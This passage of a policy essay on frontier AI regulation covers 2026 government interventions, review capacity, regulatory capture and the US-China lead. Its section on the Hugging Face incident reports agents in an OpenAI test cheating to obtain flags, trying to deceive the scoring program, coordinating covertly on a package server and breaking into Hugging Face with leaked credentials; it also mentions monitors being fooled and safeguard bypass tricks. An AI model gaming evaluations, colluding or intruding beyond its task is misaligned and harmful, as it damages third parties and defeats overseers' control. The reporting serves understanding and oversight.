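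The cyber results also provided no evidence about biological weapons or about whether Mythos would act against its instructions. Hassabis's warning about biological risks was a forecast. A legislator could accept everything Anthropic reported about Mythos and still want separate evidence before restricting models because of those other dangers.

The case for limiting access to Mythos did not require proof that it would cause harm. Giving the model to selected partners first let them fix some weaknesses while fewer criminals could use it. The evidence of the model's abilities was fairly good, but the benefit of the head start depended on how quickly the partners worked and how soon another developer released a similar model.

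### What the Hugging Face incident showed

The July 2026 incident provided evidence about what models do as well as what they can do. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to obtain a secret code called a flag. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

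OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. While looking for ways to cheat, some found they could leave messages on a server that OpenAI used to supply software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for a way to deceive it. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. Others joined in, hoping data stored there would show how the scoring worked. By 11 July they could run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In total, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

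OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the effort served no purpose because the company's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained the flag.

Early explanations of the agents' behaviour were too generous. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". A month later, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had realised the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly took part, though OpenAI quotes a few that refused. A regulator deciding in July whether to hold the model back would have had a misleading account of what the agents understood.

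The incident showed that current models can combine previously unknown weaknesses to break into another company's computers without anyone asking them to. It also showed that testing one agent at a time can miss what many agents achieve together. For example, some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which an isolated agent would have had no reason to do.

It did not prove that the products OpenAI sells would behave this way. An unreleased research model made up about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol made up most or all of the rest. The agents ran with reduced safeguards and very large computing budgets. OpenAI says that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. But Wijk and colleagues did not examine safeguards, so this remains OpenAI's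 own finding.

OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim needs some caution because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the same incident, and a known attack is easier to catch than a new one. In METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), a researcher playing the part of a misbehaving model disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

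Amodei concedes that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. He argues for slowing down because of what a more capable group of agents with the same faults might do. That is plausible, but the outside investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

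The investigation had other limits. OpenAI agreed to seven questions, and the outside analysis focused on 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. The investigators spent six days at the company. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation should cover this and might take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

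OpenAI had evidence of the problem by late May, when one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this evidence was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several such signs. In its 26 June post, METR praised OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use. Agents gained administrator access to the package server the same day. METR did not know that OpenAI's monitors would not be running on the July evaluations.

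OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" in cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Two days later, copies of the model without some of those safeguards were helping to attack Hugging Face. The judgement may still have been correct for the released product, but a product assessment does not cover what the same model does inside the company.

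OpenAI has since lowered the evidence it needs for a short halt. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping an internal test for an afternoon does little harm, so this rule can make sense even if most of the alerts are false.

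## Whether a government can review models quickly and fairly

OpenAI can stop one of its own tests within half an hour, but a government that wants to stop a release needs legal authority, people who understand the model, and a way to correct its own mistakes. The Trump administration had no licensing law to rely on when it intervened in two releases in June and July 2026. These interventions are the closest the United States has come to requiring approval for frontier models.

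### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. They would draw up classified tests of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered". A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and officials would choose together. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

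The order is narrower than any of the companies' own plans, because only cyber capabilities make a model "covered". A model that could help design a biological virus but was bad at hacking would fall outside it. The order also rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licence, and it gives nobody rights they can enforce against the government. That last clause is standard in executive orders, but it means a developer who thought its review was unfair could not sue over a breach of the order.

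### How Fable 5 went offline

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch.

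At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

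The administration and Anthropic disagree about why this happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's version, as given by David Sacks, who was Trump's AI czar until March. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made a cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow trick, which was to ask Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

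The trick came from a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one attack demonstrated in the Amazon report. If that is right, the trick gave attackers almost nothing new. But Anthropic was testing its own product during a dispute, and the letter contained no technical evidence to compare with its results.

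Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the trick more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says testers from CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after about 18 days, and that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed this publicly.

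The government helped test Fable before its release, but the trick was still discovered only afterwards. A compulsory 30-day review would probably have missed it too. So a government that reviews models in advance also needs a lawful way to act after release.

### Was it legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security notes that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Rozenshtein, a law professor, says this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

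The letter's legal basis looks weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreign nationals from all countries. It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it. When a customer in Paris asks Fable a question, the customer receives an answer, but the model stays on the provider's servers. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing rules clearly covered it.

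The government has two reasonable replies. Some answers might themselves be controlled technology, if they contain information needed to build a cyber weapon. Foreign companies can also gain some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Rozenshtein found the legal theory plausible on its face, while Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never have to settle the question.

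Anthropic had few good ways to contest the letter. A company can normally ask Commerce to reconsider a decision, but the 2018 export control law exempts the department from most of the judicial review that other agencies face. Anthropic complied. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but complained that the process used here did not meet that standard. It also warned that if recalling a model over one narrow trick became the general standard, nearly all frontier releases would stop, since no developer can make a model immune to such tricks.

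### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that officials requested this, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Altman called the limited release "bad news" on social media and said the company had planned an open launch. Officials approved the customers one by one, according to The Next Web (2026), which cited Bloomberg. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

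| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government used | An export control letter | A request |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Published standard | None | None |
| How long it took | About 18 days | 12 days from the limited launch to clearance |
| How the company could object | Ask Commerce to reconsider, or try a difficult lawsuit | Refuse, and risk a letter like Anthropic's |

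Both episodes took less than the 30 days in the executive order, so the government can evidently move fast. But senior officials were dealing with only two companies, and one of them had its best product switched off. It is much less clear whether they would be as quick with the twentieth model of the year.

### Sacks's objection, and the reply

Sacks opposes a permanent approval system. On the All-In podcast in November, he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department of AI to review frontier models. "You can't get a model released unless you address their concerns," he said, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). He expects those concerns to include "disinformation and misinformation" and thinks the reviews would lead to censorship.

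Delay makes this worry more serious. Suppose an official asks Calder to make Heron avoid a political subject, which would cost Calder $5 million. Calder thinks the demand is unlawful and expects to win an appeal, but the appeal takes a month, and Calder loses $20 million in sales for each month Heron is off the market. Calder will probably give in. An official could therefore censor Heron without the legal power to do so, because Calder would lose more by waiting than by obeying.

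Sacks's forecast is more extreme than the bill that senators were discussing before the November elections. Freedom Bunker, citing Reuters, reports that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a power to block unsafe models, and that companies could challenge a block in federal court. Cruz took part although he had criticised prior approval in 2025. But Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed, wants a cabinet-level agency that could inspect laboratories, block releases and order a pause, which is close to what Sacks describes.

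The most common reply to Sacks is that the United States already has prior approval, but without rules. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a request to OpenAI was hardly voluntary two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic's models offline. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, had reached a similar conclusion by late June in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. Sacks himself defended the action against Anthropic. He could fairly distinguish an emergency order about a specific fault from a requirement that every model be approved, but that distinction doesn't apply to GPT-5.6, which officials held back before the public had used it.

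The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, also fears political abuse, but by Republicans. It imagines officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Though the case is hypothetical, there are some grounds for suspicion. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. Neither fact proves that politics motivated Commerce, but without a published standard, Commerce can't easily show that it would have treated OpenAI the same way.

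Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. He expected officials to refuse every request until they had a standard, but they cleared both companies' models within about two weeks. How they decided is still unclear. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the review process and the definition of a frontier model among the open questions. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had still not released it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who was allowed to read it.

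Anthropic has proposed part of a public standard, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score each way around a model's safeguards on how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily other people could find it. Amazon's trick would score low for new ability, if Anthropic's tests were right. The twenty-step trick that got past Heron's filter would score higher, because it works for many attacks and any patient criminal could think of it. Officials and companies would still argue about the scores, but a judge could check whether the official had applied the standard. Since the companies are writing the standard, officials would need to test it before relying on it.

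### How a small delay becomes a queue

If American law required a 30-day review of every frontier model and developers released 24 a year, the reviews would take one team 24 × 30 = 720 days. Two teams working every day of the year would have 2 × 365 = 730 days between them, and three would have 1,095.

| | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in use, at 30 days per review | 99% | 66% |
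| Spare time in a year | 10 days | 375 days |
| Share of time in use, at 33 days per review | 108% | 72% |

With two teams, one review that runs ten days late uses up all the spare time for the year. If every review took 33 days instead of 30, the teams would end the year 62 days of work behind, or 31 days each. A developer who submitted a model on 1 January would then wait a month for its review to start, and the wait would grow by another month each year. Three teams could easily absorb the same delay.

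Releases also tend to come in clusters, because companies hurry to respond to one another. Suppose five developers submit models on 1 September, and Calder's model, Heron, is last in line. Two teams would finish reviewing the first pair on 1 October, the second pair on 31 October and Heron on 30 November. A third team would bring Heron's date forward to 31 October. But that team might look wasteful for most of the year, and a legislator looking to save money would be tempted to cut it.

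The figure of 24 launches is invented and could easily be too low. GPT-5.6 was a single launch of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna. If all 24 launches included three models and each model needed its own review, the work would take up nearly all of six teams' time. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a model needs another review when it gets a new filter, like the one Anthropic trained in June.

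A queue like this is a reason to hire more reviewers and a weak argument against reviewing models at all. American drug makers faced long waits at the Food and Drug Administration until 1992, when Congress began charging them fees to pay for more reviewers. Approval times then fell considerably. Hassabis's plan, which the industry would mostly fund, could shorten AI reviews in the same way.

### CAISI's powers and resources

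The obvious reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration reorganised and renamed it. It works through voluntary agreements with developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*), so it can't demand a model or stop a release. The June order doesn't name the center, but it gives a consulting role to the Commerce Department, which houses it.

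CAISI was also weakened when the administration needed it. Ball writes that senior officials fired its new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him. The remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis that followed Mythos and could not talk to other agencies. The order can't have covered the whole period, because CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls.

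Money is another difficulty. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute. If a review team needs 20 specialists who each cost $500,000 a year, including their equipment, $10 million would pay for one team for a year. That team could review about 12 models, half of the 24. Three teams would cost $30 million a year, well within the $100 million a year that the draft Great American AI Act would authorise for CAISI.

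Even with that budget, CAISI might struggle to hire 60 such people. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks computing power for tests would be fairly cheap. Experts the companies also want to hire would cost more, as would computers secure enough for classified work. Hatheway reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. The licensed private testers Amodei proposes could pay industry salaries, so they might expand faster than a government agency.

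Khan would still have the government do the assessments itself. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so she doubts that Congress needs to build a market of private assessors, and a government team would be easier to keep independent of the companies. The number of reviews would be small enough to support her view as long as each laboratory releases only a few models a year. If every version needs its own review, she accepts that a mixture of public and private testers might be reasonable.

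### What happens when the deadline passes

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the plan that Khan examines, published on 2 June, OpenAI asks Congress to require a CAISI evaluation, but not CAISI's approval, before the most capable models are released to the public. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

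Khan calls this rule a central weakness of the plan, because the requirement would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. Suppose the deadline is 45 days and the same five models arrive on 1 September. By 16 October, CAISI has finished reviewing two of them, is halfway through two more, and hasn't opened Heron's file, but all five can go on sale. A developer that expected a bad report would also have a reason to submit its model when the queue was longest.

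OpenAI can reply that without a deadline, an agency could block a model by doing nothing, and the company would have no decision to appeal. OpenAI also wants the requirement to begin only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. That is sensible, but CAISI's capacity may not stay sufficient from year to year, and Congress could cut its budget after the requirement had begun.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. With 30 extra days, the teams would finish four of the five models and get halfway through Heron. Whether Calder should wait longer, until 30 November, depends on how much damage Heron could do. At the rate in the earlier example, the 45-day delay after the original deadline would cost about $150 million. If Heron could cause a $50 billion attack, a finished review would prevent about $800 million of expected damage (a 2 per cent chance of danger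 × an 80 per cent chance of catching it × $50 billion), so Calder should wait. If the worst case is a $1 billion attack, the review would prevent only $16 million, and Calder should release Heron.

A law could use this difference to decide what happens when a review is unfinished at its deadline. Reviewers could spend the first few days checking only for the most destructive abilities, such as help with biological weapons. A model that showed signs of such an ability would stay off the market until its review was complete, and any other model could go on sale when the deadline passed. In September's queue, the two teams could have done this quick check on all five models within a week or two, before starting any full review. The time limit should start only when CAISI has received a working copy of the model and all the records it asked for, so that developers can't use up the time by withholding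 them.

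## Whether approval rules favour the largest companies

More reviewers would shorten the queue, but every developer would still have to prepare for its review, which is easier for a company with thousands of employees than for one with thirty. Critics of Anthropic and OpenAI suspect that this is why those companies ask for regulation. They call it regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it governs, for instance by keeping out competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not involve corruption.

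### How a safety rule can protect established companies

Many compliance costs are fixed. A security audit costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large company pays far less per customer.

Officials also need technical advice, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that this expertise comes from dominant companies with interests of their own. An official who has to write a test for Heron would naturally ask people who have tested similar models, and many of them work at the leading laboratories. They may, in good faith, recommend tests like their own, which their employers already know how to pass.

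A licence can also keep newcomers out. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. But that board decided whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could object. Congress ended this control in 1978 but kept safety certification, and many new airlines then started flying. So a safety licence doesn't necessarily keep newcomers out. Still, two manufacturers build nearly all large passenger jets, whose designs need the FAA's approval. Certification is only part of the reason, because designing a jet would cost billions even without it. Frontier models are also expensive to develop.

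Industries other than AI might also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will threaten the income of lawyers, media companies, health care providers and educators. Any of these groups could press a central AI regulator to hold back a safe model that competes with them.

### What a fixed cost does to companies of different sizes

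Suppose complying with a law costs every covered developer $5 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| $20 million | 25% | Nothing |

Without an exemption, the smallest company pays 2,500 times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest one. The exemption removes that burden but makes costs jump at the revenue threshold. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes in $2 million more but incurs $5 million in costs, so it might prefer not to grow. Duties that increase in stages, like those in the FRONTIER Act's three tiers, make the jump smaller.

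The exemption also leaves Heron uncovered, although Calder could afford the $5 million cost, which is 25 per cent of its revenue but only 1.25 per cent of the $400 million it spends on research. A company that can pay to train a frontier model can usually pay to have it tested. Legislators could cover Calder and still spare ordinary start-ups by setting the spending threshold well below the $1 billion in Anthropic's framework.

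Anthropic has become more generous to smaller rivals. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million and asked start-ups for their views. By June 2026 the company had raised the figure to $500 million, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to burden start-ups.

### Sacks's argument about small custom models

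David Sacks, who now co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, has made this claim for over a year. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Jack Clark of Anthropic replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry.

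On 30 November 2026, Sacks responded to Amodei's essay with a more specific argument. He said big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sold a single family of models. But he thought the plan would fail for "the long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise", as VandeHei and Allen quote him.

If every model needed a $50,000 assessment, a laboratory that sells one model to 10,000 businesses would pay $5 per customer. A small company that builds a separate model for each of its 200 customers would pay $10 million, or $50,000 per customer. A law requiring a full assessment of every model would therefore favour general-purpose models over custom ones, even between companies of the same size.

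It is less clear whether Anthropic's rules would cover those custom models. Sacks objects to the threshold of 10^25 operations, which is about a hundredth of what leading models now require, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and one of 10^27 about $1.4 billion. Many start-ups could pay for the smaller run, and it will get cheaper as chips improve.

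Under Anthropic's June framework, a start-up that spends $14 million on training is exempt unless it also passes one of the financial thresholds. Sacks criticised a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic told Reuters that the draft represents its framework. Sacks is right about the draft's reach if it leaves out the framework's financial thresholds, but if it includes them, a start-up would have to become a large company before the rules applied to it.

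His argument is stronger for a company above the financial threshold that adapts a large open-weight model for each of its clients. Training the original model may have taken far more than 10^25 operations, while the adaptation took very few. The framework does not say whether each adapted version would count as a covered model. A law could deal with this by requiring one assessment of the original, and another only if an adaptation added a dangerous ability or removed a safeguard.

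Amodei replied to such criticism in his November essay that the regulation Anthropic supports applies "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies", as quoted by Hot Air. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those people can download and modify. That worry is a reason to test small models for dangerous abilities, but most custom models do routine work such as sorting invoices, and a cheap preliminary check should be enough for them.

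Craft Ventures, the investment firm Sacks co-founded, backed an AI start-up for government contractors while he was advising the White House, according to tportal's *Trumpov kripto-AI car napao Anthropic, razlog je zanimljiv*. He said that he and the firm had sold most of their AI holdings. His investments don't determine whether his point about fixed costs is right.

### Who pays the evaluators

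Approval rules could also favour particular companies if the people who assess models are too close to those companies. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Other critics have listed specific ties, and their claims vary in accuracy and importance.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law. His ties to the company are public record, but checking the claim about funding would require METR's accounts. If the claim is right, this indirect tie could make METR's staff reluctant to offend Anthropic, but it would not give Anthropic control over them. METR says it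 takes no money from AI companies, which is compatible with the magazine's claim because Open Philanthropy is not an AI company.

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, according to the company's 2021 announcement. Townhall wrongly names Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation finances AI safety work, as the lead investor; the announcement lists him as one of several others. Townhall also says that groups funded through Tallinn's giving publicised a former Anthropic employee's warnings. If so, this shows who pays for some of the campaigning, but not whether an evaluator would approve a dangerous model. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, which both tested Fable 5's safeguards, are government bodies, so Hot Air is too sweeping when it calls all outside auditors "legally separate from Anthropic, but not functionally so".

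Direct payment matters more. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, but the figure comes from a hostile opinion article and needs confirmation from one of the two companies. If the figure is right, the contract brings in $200 million a year, about 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture could afford to lose that, but the managers responsible for the contract might fear losing it. Accenture has also had a commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, which gives it another reason to want Claude to succeed.

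Anthropic's June framework is stricter than such an arrangement because it calls for evaluators without financial ties to the developer. Anthropic (2026) also wants evaluators to disclose their funding and shareholdings. It suggests paying them from a common industry fund and making staff wait before they move between evaluators and developers. In high-stakes cases, a government agency could assign highly rated evaluators at random.

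Suppose three evaluators are available. Two would catch the fault in Heron's filter 80 per cent of the time, and the third would catch it 20 per cent of the time. If Calder chooses its own evaluator, it can pick the third. If an agency assigns one at random, the chance of catching the fault rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

The October draft dropped much of this protection. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Under those terms, Calder could not promise a bonus for a good report, but it could still replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

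Evaluators without financial ties to developers still depend on them for access. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, from the newsletter thezvi, complains that the laboratories have not fully kept their promise of employee-like access, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A legal right of access would help, because evaluators could publish embarrassing findings without worrying about losing access.

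### What researchers have measured

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry might capture American regulation. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. These are informed opinions, and the study does not measure how often capture happens. But they suggest that Sacks is describing only one kind of capture, in which companies want more regulation.

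The October draft may be an example of the other kind. Hashim reports that if the Commerce Department asked a judge to block a model, the judge would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. Hashim concludes that Anthropic put its business interests first. Charlie Bullock, however, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, according to CNA, though he thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the section on state laws.

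The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, provides better evidence on whether regulation helps large companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of tools for advertising, analytics and other tasks. Within a week, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15 per cent. The websites dropped small suppliers more readily than large ones, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators scrutinised most. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half.

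These results support Sacks's general concern, but the GDPR covers companies of almost every size, while most frontier AI proposals exempt small ones. They also suggest that customers might avoid small suppliers even if the law exempted them. The websites chose to drop small suppliers, perhaps because large ones seemed legally safer. A hospital could similarly refuse to buy an exempt model because no licensed evaluator had checked it. Calder would then have to pay for an assessment that the law did not require, or lose the sale.

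Nobody appears to have published a measured cost of complying with a frontier AI law. California's SB 53 is less than a year old, and the largest developers already did much of what it requires, so the additional cost would be hard to isolate. If Anthropic's reported payments to Accenture are any guide, $5 million could be far too low for continuous assessment inside a company. A cost of $200 million a year would be 0.4 per cent of revenue for the $50 billion company, 40 per cent for the $500 million company and ten times the revenue of the $20 million company. At that cost, an exemption that ended suddenly at $500 million in revenue would seriously hinder growth.

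### Telling self-interest from sincere concern

A rule can be right even if a company benefits from it. In the 1980s DuPont, then the largest maker of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, came to support an international limit on them. It stood to profit from selling substitutes, but the chemicals were harmful either way. Likewise, if Heron can break into hospital computer systems, a law that delays it may benefit Calder's rivals, but it still makes hospitals safer.

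Motives matter more for the details, where a company can shape a good rule to suit itself. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors would ask for thresholds low enough to cover those competitors, freedom to choose its evaluators, and immunity from lawsuits once it had complied. Anthropic's public proposals mostly don't match that list. Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay ignored product liability, which grows with the harm a product does, unlike the cost of an audit. But his November plan would keep developers liable even if they complied. The October draft's approach to choosing evaluators is closer to what such a company would want.

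OpenAI's June plan raises a similar question. Khan observes that it specifies the override of state law in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the institutions that would assess models. OpenAI would benefit from the override immediately, while policymakers would have to build most of the rest. The difference in detail may only mean that preemption is easier to write than a new system of assessment. OpenAI's response to a bill that delayed preemption until the assessors were at work would be better evidence of its intentions.

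The waiting period that Amodei wants is another test. If Calder has the best model, a 60-day wait before it can use Heron to develop a successor slows Calder more than its rivals. If Calder is behind, the rule gives it time to catch up. A company that supports the rule while it leads is therefore giving up some of its lead, and one that stops supporting the rule when it takes the lead probably wanted it to slow others. Internal documents could reveal more, particularly if they showed executives predicting which competitors a threshold would hurt, or estimating the danger as much lower than they did in public. The lawsuit that four non-profit groups filed in November could uncover such documents if it reaches the exchange of evidence.

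## Whether slowing would give rivals the lead, and whether it could be verified

A waiting period that reduces Calder's lead over other American companies could also reduce the United States' lead over China. How serious that is depends on how big the lead is, how fast a slowdown would use it up, and whether anyone could tell if a rival was slowing down too.

### How far ahead American companies are

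Amodei wrote in November that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). His wording makes this closer to an upper limit than an average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an average lag of about seven months, as measured by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch counts from the day a model becomes public, but ChinaTalk adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out. Brookings puts the lag at "several months or more".

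Other estimates measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI has put the gap at about four months, and Britain's AI Security Institute has put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. These estimates give a rough idea of how soon after Heron's release a criminal could download an equally capable model, whoever built it. The gap may differ from the Chinese lag. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but American companies publish weights too, and some Chinese models are closed.

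The United States' lead over China can also be smaller than the average in the abilities that matter most. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests programs on its own. A model needs this skill to break into networks or help build its successor.

The same lag in months can mean different gaps in ability, depending on how fast ability is growing. A model seven months behind has about 30 per cent of the leader's ability if ability on some scale doubles every four months, and about 55 per cent if it doubles every eight.

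### How long the lead would last

Suppose pacing delays each generation of American models by two or three months, about as long as the waiting period Amodei wants, and does not delay Chinese laboratories.

| Lead at the start | Generations until it is gone, losing 2 months each | Losing 3 months each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 2 |
| 7 months | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 9 months | 4.5 | 3 |
| 12 months | 6 | 4 |

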